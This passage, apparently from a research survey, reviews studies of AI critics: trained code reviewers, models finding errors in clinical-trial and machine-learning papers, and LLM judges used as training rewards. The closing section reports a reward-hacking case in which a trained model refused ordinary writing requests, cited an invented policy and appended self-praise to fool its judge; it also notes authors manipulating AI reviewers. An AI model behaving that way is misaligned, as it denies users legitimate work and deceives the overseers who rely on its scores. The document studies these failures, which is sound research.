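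The rubric most clearly helped the critic transfer between agents. When choosing from four attempts, a critic trained on outcomes alone beat random choice by 7.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5's work but fell 8.1 points below it on Claude Opus 4.5's. With the rubric, the critic beat random choice on both, by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively. But the rubric lowered the AUROC for predicting merges from 0.64 to 0.58. It helped predict code survival only when training counted a segment as successful if all its code survived. Two other ways of using the survival scores gave AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.54.

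### Predicting whether an experiment will work

Agents that improve machine-learning programs can test whether an idea works, but each test requires training a model, which takes a lot of time and compute. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict from a description whether a proposed change would improve a program. They first trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, to imitate critiques written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding correct predictions of an improvement, a tie or a loss.

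The trained critics were right on 60.7% and 63.3% of test cases, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. The scores reported for another model imply that at least 58% of the test changes were improvements. A critic that always predicted an improvement would therefore have beaten Gemini and scored within about five points of the best trained critic.

Reinforcement learning helped only when the critic had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria. When a 9-billion-parameter critic could reason in any form, its score fell from 54.6% to 40.3% as it wrote shorter analyses and came to rely on shortcuts.

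The researchers then had Gemini propose 16 ideas at a time and tested only the one that the critic preferred. On 20 tasks outside the critics' training, the average score was 30.4 without a critic, 32.5 with the untrained 9B model and 34.2 with the trained one. More than half of the gain came from using a critic at all, even an untrained one. The largest improvement was on language-model tasks, but critic training added almost nothing there, with the untrained model scoring 32.5 and the trained one 32.6.

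Bai and colleagues also used the critics' predictions as rewards to train models that propose ideas. In the main experiment, the critic judged each idea 16 times, and a real test replaced the majority judgment if more than three judgments disagreed with it. Only 36.3% of ideas needed a real test, so a limit of 10,000 tests allowed about 110 training steps instead of 40. The 9B model's average score rose from 18.8 to 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every idea got a real test.

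In a further run, the 35B proposer trained for up to 160 steps with the critic as its only source of reward and no real tests. Its performance generally improved on the two tasks reported, clustering and graph generation. The critic had trained on both tasks, so this run doesn't show that it could guide a proposer on unfamiliar ones. Results from two selected tasks also can't rule out that proposers learned to raise the critic's score on other tasks without doing better work, which is a risk whenever a model trains against a judge's score.

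### Code reviewers in everyday use

Companies now run AI reviewers on large numbers of pull requests, which tests critics on code that their developers did not select. OpenAI trained its reviewer for the job, as part of GPT-5-Codex. Human evaluators found that its comments on recent changes to open-source projects were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5, a general model. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

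P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Reporting a bug that would waste two hours is worthwhile if the report has more than a 21% chance of being right. A style suggestion that saves 15 minutes must have about an 86% chance of being right. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

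Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by Codex, which shares the reviewer's underlying model. As researchers reduced the reviewer's reasoning time, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster in Codex's code than in people's. Blind spots shared by Codex and the reviewer could explain both results, but so could differences in the kinds of bugs that Codex and people introduce.

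SWE-Check, a bug finder from the companies Cognition and Applied Compute, gives a more direct measure of transfer. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes training an open model with reinforcement learning on past code changes, using bugs that developers had later fixed as ground truth. The model was scored from 0 to 1 by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for reported bugs. On new examples from the same source as the training data, training closed a 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6. On bugs from Cognition's own code, it narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. Training clearly helped on unfamiliar code too, but the model was still far behind a general model there.

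An early version raised many false alarms, so the developers switched to a target that favours precision (P) over recall (R):

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

This formula applies to averages over many code changes, so they approximated it with a reward of ½P + R for each change. Recall gets the larger weight because improving the lower of the two quantities raises the formula's value more. By that calculation, the model's recall at the start was about a third of its precision. If a change had no known bugs, reporting nothing earned the full reward and reporting anything earned zero, so the method also penalises the model for finding a real bug that nobody has fixed yet.

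Other widely used reviewers rely on general models. Cursor builds Bugbot on the best models available and its own techniques, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a similar approach. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false alarms. It does not mention special training. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

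Independent studies differ widely on how developers respond to AI reviewers' comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 open-source projects up to November 2025 and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had left 15,652 of 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers unresolved, and so had marked about 71% as resolved. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) used a language model to judge whether developers had dealt with each comment before merging.

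Much of the variation comes from what each source counts as acceptance.

| Source | Reviewer | What counts as acceptance | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code Review | Engineer does not mark the finding incorrect | Over 99 |
| Zhao | Bugbot | Model judges that the developer addressed it | 78.1 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 71 |
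| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Author changes the code | 52.7 |
| Zhao | Codex | Model judges that the developer addressed it | 45.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | Project adopts the suggested code | 16.6 |

None of these rates strictly measures precision. A developer may ignore a false alarm without marking it incorrect, or close a discussion without changing anything. A rejected comment isn't necessarily a false alarm either. When Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong and that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. In the second case, the reviewer may have described the code accurately but lacked the developer's reason for writing it that way.

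Bugbot's lead over Codex suggests that a reviewer built on general models can match or beat one trained for code review. But Cursor, which makes Bugbot, counted the results, and the two products reviewed different pull requests. Bugbot also turns developers' reactions into written rules for later reviews, so it adapts to a project without retraining the models.

Acceptance rates also leave out the bugs that a reviewer missed, which tests with labelled bugs can measure. In CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labelled bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 20% more in harder reviews where the problem spanned several files. A specialised reviewer built on an older model therefore has to compete with general models that keep getting better at finding bugs.

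## How well do models find errors in research papers?

The best general models of 2026 caught nearly all the errors that researchers planted in reports of clinical trials. In a separate study of scientific papers, experts rated a larger share of criticisms as useful when they came from one model than when they came from the best human reviewer. But no study has shown that training on problem solving produced this skill.

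Reviewing research is a hard test of whether checking skill transfers, because no program can grade a review and other reviewers' decisions are an unreliable standard for judging one. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

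Researchers therefore test AI reviewers in other ways. They can plant errors in a paper and measure recall, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. They can also have experts grade each criticism, which measures precision, the share of criticisms that are correct, but not how many errors the reviewer missed. Asking editors which of two reviews is better measures neither recall nor precision, since a review can win by being clearer or more thorough and still miss the worst flaw.

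### Errors planted in clinical trials

*Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* (2026), a preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, builds on a 2008 study of human reviewers. In that study, 607 reviewers assessed three trial reports without knowing that the researchers had added errors, such as a flawed method of randomly assigning patients. They caught 27% of the errors, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish account of the preprint. The best of the 15 models Rust's team tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, caught 96%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 94%, and models with downloadable weights caught between 66% and 89%.

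The models could have seen the 2008 reports during training. Rust's team therefore repeated the test with 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Gomenyuk, 2026) explains that the new set contained the same 14 kinds of error. The detection rate reached 99%, so memory of the old papers cannot explain the result. Two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden. Their scores might still have favoured a model from their own family, but the fixed key limits that risk, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as high.

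The comparison with people is less fair. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in *Science*, noting that a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also had the advantage of modern reporting standards that were not yet in wide use in 2008. Even so, 27% is in line with other evidence about human reviewers. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a result in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine planted errors, and nearly a quarter of them found at most one.

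Rust's team also checked for false alarms by giving the models unaltered papers, and the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases. If a case means one paper checked for one of the 14 kinds of error, the models would report two to four faults per unaltered paper on average. If it means a whole paper, they would report none in most unaltered papers.

Some of those objections may have been right. The models criticised papers from leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went further than the results supported. An analysis of 463 abstracts from five leading journals found only 67% overall compliance with CONSORT, the standard recommendations for reporting trials, which is another reason to expect real lapses. Gomenyuk adds that an error in a trial report doesn't necessarily mean the trial itself was seriously flawed.

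### Errors planted in machine-learning papers

*FLAWS*, a 2025 benchmark by Xi, Rao, Shah and colleagues, gave much lower scores. The researchers started with machine-learning papers that had passed peer review for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alter the papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. After they filtered out trivial edits, 713 pairs of a paper and an error remained.

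The models had to point to the passage containing the error. Each model ranked suspicious passages, and the researchers checked whether the planted error was among the first three or the first ten. The table gives the percentage of errors found.

| Model | Within first three | Within first ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
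| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 19.8 |

GPT-5 was about as likely to rank the planted error fourth to tenth as in the top three. It often noticed the error without recognising that it was the one that undermined the paper. If it always listed ten passages, only about 4% of them contained the planted error. Some of the others may have contained real errors, because a published paper can have errors that the answer key doesn't include. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce the number of such errors.

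Differences in design help explain the gap between 39% and 96%. Rust's team used 14 recurring kinds of error in a field with strict, well-documented methods, so a model that knows the usual requirements can check them one by one. Each error in *FLAWS* depends on its paper's argument, so no checklist would include it. Models in *FLAWS* also had to locate the error within a limited number of guesses, so naming the right kind of problem in a review would not have been enough.

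The models in the trial study were also newer, and models had already been improving quickly before then. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it so often found no errors that they replaced it with Sonnet 4.5. Newer models probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Even the weakest of the 15 models in the trial study caught 53% of the errors, which suggests that the test was easier, unless all 15 were better reviewers than GPT-5. Running the same models on both sets would separate the effect of newer models from that of an easier test.

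How well a model finds errors also depends on its instructions. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah with 13 papers, each containing one planted error. GPT-4 did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked to look for errors. A test that asks for errors may therefore overstate how many a model would mention in an ordinary review.

### Errors that nobody planted

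Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that scientists make. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to look for errors in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average number of objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. This trend is harder to interpret than the individual errors, because the model would find more errors in longer papers even if authors were no more careless than before.

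If ICML papers have similar numbers of errors, the models in *FLAWS* may have used many of their guesses on real mistakes and received no credit for them. But a slip in a formula usually matters less than an error that invalidates a main claim, so a good reviewer should still have ranked the planted error higher.

Qazinform also reports that researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML in 2026 and test them by rerunning experiments where possible. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight. An agent can fail to reproduce a sound result because it lacks the data or makes a mistake, so these figures don't show how many claims were wrong.

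Authors can better judge whether an objection is right. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments before submitting. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, although researchers it had helped may have been more likely to answer. The survey doesn't measure recall or precision, because it counted authors rather than errors or objections.

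### Criticisms graded by experts

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to grade individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in physics, biology, medicine and related fields. The scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms, some written by the journals' own reviewers and some by three models. The models worked as agents that could read the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, and could search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

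The graders first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and for those that were at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. All figures except the significance ratings are percentages, averaged over papers.

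| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models also scored slightly higher than that reviewer, but those differences could be due to chance. All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the human's. GPT-5.2 scored higher overall mainly because it raised more important points, but the graders agreed least about importance. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and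 on its importance only 60% of the time.

The combined measure also favours short reviews. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, so they had to choose their strongest, while the average human review contained about nine. Across the study, 544 ratings of the top-rated humans' criticisms met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's. An author would therefore have received about twice as many such criticisms from the top-rated human review, but would also have had to read more weak ones. The scientists preferred the top-rated human's review on slightly more than half of the papers and considered GPT-5.2's at least as good on the other 48.6%.

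The limit of five criticisms probably kept valid ones out of the models' reviews. Kim and colleagues used the study to build an automatic benchmark, in which a model grades the criticisms. Recall is the share of good human criticisms that an AI reviewer also raises. When they allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15 criticisms instead of five, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its precision from 93.8% to 95.5%.

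Those precision figures look too high, however. The benchmark puts GPT-5.2's precision at 88.9%, but the scientists found that only 60.0% of the model's criticisms met all three standards. The two figures for Gemini 3.0 Pro are close, at 53.4% and 50.2%. The benchmark uses a slightly smaller set of papers, but that is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. The grading model may overrate the kind of criticism that GPT models write. The benchmark's recall figures also need careful interpretation, because an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human reviewers missed.

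### What AI reviewers get wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints from the scientists' written comments into 16 recurring weaknesses in the models' reviews. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The detail was missing, but experiments at CERN normally keep such material internal, and the grader considered the objection irrelevant. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

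In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a model had said something was missing when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction in seven lines and an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the agents losing details when they summarise files that exceed what a model can process at once.

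The models' main strengths were checking statistics and methods carefully, mentioned in 45 comments, and reading the code, mentioned in 28. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the submitted code and noticed that readers could not tell which of two versions of the method the researchers had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who graded the comment said they rarely read code because it takes too long.

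### Do several AI reviewers add much?

Adding AI reviewers increases the variety of criticisms less than adding human reviewers does. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism with every criticism of the same paper by another reviewer, and counted two as matching if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. When the reviewers were two models, 21% of pairs matched, compared with 3% when they were two people. Models similarly agree with each other in their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

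Part of this sevenfold difference arises because the AI reviews contain fewer criticisms. Suppose that each reviewer makes n criticisms and that a quarter of them have exactly one match in the other review. Then n/4 of the n² possible pairs match, a share of 1/(4n). For human reviews with 8.8 criticisms, that is 2.8%, close to the measured figure. For AI reviews with 4.2 criticisms, the same rate of agreement gives 6.0%. Length therefore accounts for about a doubling, but 21% is still more than three times what human-like agreement would produce. The models may also have chosen more of the same points because they were instructed to pick a few main ones.

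An AI reviewer overlaps with a human reviewer about as much as another human does. A single model raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human raised 25.8%. No human made about a quarter of the models' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct, so adding one model to a human panel adds new, mostly valid points. But replacing the whole panel with models would lose many of the human criticisms. Three models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that people had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

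### Which review do editors prefer?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole reviews and used a better human baseline than the 2008 trial study. Their 134 human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers before journal submission. The service asks reviewers to read the entire paper and be comprehensive, which removes the objection that they might have stopped at the first serious flaw. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

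Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers in two setups. In one, it received the manuscript and the instructions given to human reviewers, with no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews on topics it had chosen in advance for each paper, so a paper without figures, for example, was not judged on figures.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten, that is 26 of 30 judgements, but the judgements are not independent, because the editors read the same pairs and all three would prefer the AI review to a poor human one.

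A model judge may also prefer text that another model wrote. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and they report that the AI reviews won in every analysis. The editors' verdicts protect better against this bias but cover far fewer papers.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that models were wrong more often than the top-rated human. But King and Worthington used a newer model, papers from other fields, and a narrower measure. Checking a claim against the manuscript catches a reviewer who says a procedure is missing when it is there, but is less likely to catch one who demands something the field doesn't expect, which was the most common complaint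 in Kim and colleagues' study.

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of human and AI reviews, with mixed results. In one, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from models rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

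In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave argues that King and Worthington's paper is interesting but claims more than it establishes. He also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper, and found that the review confirmed and extended his own criticisms. He worries more broadly that a journal's prompt could lock in whatever standards dominate a field when the prompt is written. King and Worthington share some of this worry, and warn that AI reviews could make research more uniform. They did not measure whether authors wrote better papers after receiving the AI reviews.

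### When authors try to please the reviewer

No one in these studies wrote their paper to deceive a model, but authors who try may succeed. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that people can trick AI reviewers into giving papers higher scores. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work by Ye and colleagues, who found that authors could easily manipulate language-model reviewers and that the models favoured papers by well-known authors. These findings concern how a model rates a paper more than whether it can find a particular mistake, but an editor who relies on the score would be vulnerable to both the manipulation and the bias.

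Honest use could also weaken the check. An author can revise a draft until a model finds no serious errors in it. If the journal then uses the same model, it will miss most of the remaining errors. Suppose a model catches 80% of errors and the author corrects all of those. The paper is much better, but a second check by the same model will catch far less than 80% of what is left. Using a different model helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses, and the overlap between AI reviewers suggests that it often doesn't.

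How well models find errors matters because AI reviewing is already common. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half of those who review papers had used AI tools to do so. In 2026, the AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews.

### What could explain the skill?

None of the models in Rust's study had special training in assessing medical papers, according to GeekWeek. Their skill therefore seems to have transferred from other training, which could be of several kinds. Developers may, for example, have trained the models to criticise other kinds of work, as OpenAI did for code, but they seldom disclose such training in detail.

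Models could also have learned during pretraining what reviewers object to, since scientific papers, reporting guidelines and many peer reviews are available online. Kim and colleagues used papers whose reviews the journals had published, some as early as 2020, and blocking the publisher's sites would not remove what a model had already seen in training. Each model raised only about a quarter of a human reviewer's points, so the models did not simply repeat those reviews, but they could still have learned from thousands of others.

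The models' strengths and weaknesses suggest that problem-solving practice may have helped them find errors. They were good at checking statistics, reading code and comparing one part of a paper with another, which resemble tasks that a program can score. They were poor at knowing what a field considers normal, which they would not learn from answer keys in mathematics or programming. However, a model trained only on text might show the same pattern, because papers explain their statistics but seldom state what everyone in the field takes for granted.

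Newer models have not always been better reviewers. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 47.4 for GPT-5.2 to 41.4 for GPT-5.4, and from 50.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 50.5 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 scored lower partly because it made fewer criticisms, and its score rose to 58.6 when it was allowed up to 15. The number of criticisms a model makes can therefore affect its score more than a difference between generations does. Even a steady rise in scores would not show that reinforcement learning had caused it, since successive releases also differ in other ways.

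## Can these models judge open-ended work, and do their judgements survive training?

Training can make a model a better judge of writing, advice and conversation, at least on benchmarks. But a high benchmark score is a poor guide to what happens when another model is trained to get high ratings from the judge. In the most thorough test so far, a small model learned to refuse ordinary writing tasks and praise its own refusals, and a strong judge scored it among the best models at creative writing.

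### Turning taste into a task with known verdicts

Training a model to judge responses with reinforcement learning requires labels for its verdicts, but open-ended tasks such as writing an email have no answer key. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) created labels by deliberately making one response worse. They took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For each prompt, a language model wrote an altered version of the request and then answered that instead. For example, if a user asked for an email declining a wedding invitation, the altered request might be for an email declining a business meeting. The resulting email would be a poor answer to the original request, even if it was well written.

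The judge reads the original request and both responses, then reasons in writing before choosing one. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the response written for that request and 0 for choosing the other. Another 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse response had a wrong final answer. The method is therefore RLVR applied to verdicts, using GRPO, even though most of the prompts have no single right answer.

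Judges that compare two responses often change their verdict when the order changes. After training on both orders, the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge still did so on 36.8% of pairs in one test. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders cut this to 28.7%. Another version scores each response separately, so the order can't affect it, but it gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of cases.

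The table compares the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge with the model it started from and with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The figures are the percentages of pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Benchmark | Before training | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 85.4 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| PPE Preference (people's choices between chatbots) | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
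| PPE Correctness (right and wrong answers) | 65.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 69.5 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench (right and wrong answers by GPT-4o) | 48.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval (requests with several conditions) | 52.2 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

J1 beat R1 only on RewardBench. It led there on ordinary chat (96.1 to 95.3), difficult chat (90.1 to 83.6) and safety (91.9 to 86.4), but trailed on reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 is the better judge of tasks without a checkable answer. However, they used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which favours J1 on that benchmark. R1 scored higher on the benchmark that records people's preferences.

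Training also improved J1's agreement with people much less than its other scores. The 70B model gained 7.2 points at recognising correct answers but only 0.4 at predicting people's choices, although more than three quarters of its training prompts were ordinary chats. The 8B model gained 3.9 points at predicting people's choices. The training pairs probably explain the small gains. A judge trained on them learns to notice when a response doesn't fit the request, but people comparing two chatbots often choose between responses that both fit, and may decide on tone or depth.

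J1's lead over R1 on RewardBench may not come from reinforcement learning, either. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, scored 93.8 after training on the same pairs with a method that uses stored comparisons instead of fresh attempts.

### Does practice with answer keys improve open-ended work?

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied how training transfers between checkable and open-ended tasks, although it measured how well models produce answers, not how well they judge them. RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the source of the reward, so comparing two finished models can't show which of these matters. The study varied them separately.

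They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier that had the known answers or a reward model that did not. The verifier was a rule-based program for mathematics and a small model for the other subjects.

The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems (MATH500) and coding problems (HumanEval) that each copy solved. The last two columns show win rates in open-ended conversation, where a judge model compares each response with one from a fixed rival model.

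| Prompts and reward | Mathematics | Coding | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

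Gains in mathematics and coding barely depended on the prompts or the reward. The copy trained on chat solved almost as many mathematics problems as the one trained on mathematics with an answer key. The gap was a little wider on the hardest competition problems, where the copy trained with the answer key scored 14.3% and the chat copy scored 11.7%.

In conversation, the copies trained with a verifier levelled off well below the one trained on chat. More data didn't solve this. General-Reasoner-4B, trained with the same kind of verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests. With the reward model, scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended. Training with the verifier still improved conversation a great deal, but the starting model hadn't been trained to answer requests, so part of that gain may come from learning to give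 an orderly answer.

The conversation scores depend on the judge model's preferences, as did the result in which GPT-5.5 preferred AI-written reviews of research papers. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.2% to 21.9% for the chat-trained copy and from 29.9% to 8.9% for the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier. The chat-trained copy kept its lead, but the absolute win rates mean little by themselves.

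These results do not show whether practice with answer keys makes a model a better judge of conversation. They do show that a reward for correct answers leaves out much of what judges value in a response, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on that reward to get better at judging those qualities. A direct test would have each copy pick the better response in pairs that people had already compared.

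The reward model in this experiment had no answer key, yet training against it improved mathematics almost as much as training against an answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognise some aspects of correct reasoning. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to solve these problems and needed only light training to do so reliably. Its mathematics score had already risen to 76.4% after 1,000 chat prompts.

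### Training against a judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of responses may do badly as a source of reward, because training keeps pushing the model towards responses that score well. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University (2026; a different team from the one behind *Trust, But Verify*) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used the smaller judges' scores as reward to train other models, and had the reference judge score those models' responses.

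Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The judges without reasoning had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned from about 164,000 scored responses. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO for a reward of

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

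where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ is the small judge's. A reply without a valid score earned −1.

Liu and colleagues found that this second stage helped mainly by fixing the format of the judges' replies. The share that were malformed, such as ones that repeated endlessly, fell from between 5% and 10% to under 1%. The reward formula helps explain this. A judge that is two points off still earns 0.95, so a malformed reply loses far more reward than an ordinary misjudgement. With eight attempts per question, between a third and just over half of the groups would contain at least one malformed reply, and the judges would mainly learn to avoid those. The skill they had before this stage came largely from imitation.

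The researchers used the judges to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The table compares five of the judges. Agreement measures how closely each judge matched the reference judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column describes how the reference judge scored the models trained with each small judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores during training |
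|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stay low or fall |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on fixed responses did not predict which judges would work as rewards. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet models learned to exploit it. Models trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from those judges while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent it.

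The models trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges used a trick to get high scores from the reference judge, which the researchers discovered when they read the responses. The models had seemed at first to avoid the problem, because their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct and helpful, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers read 100 of this model's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

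The researchers had expected some manipulation and had already included rules against it in the judge's instructions. Adding warnings about this trick also failed to stop it. The trick even worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model won 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On difficult general prompts, it won only 39.1% of the time. The other two models trained against these judges did not match its results on the benchmark.

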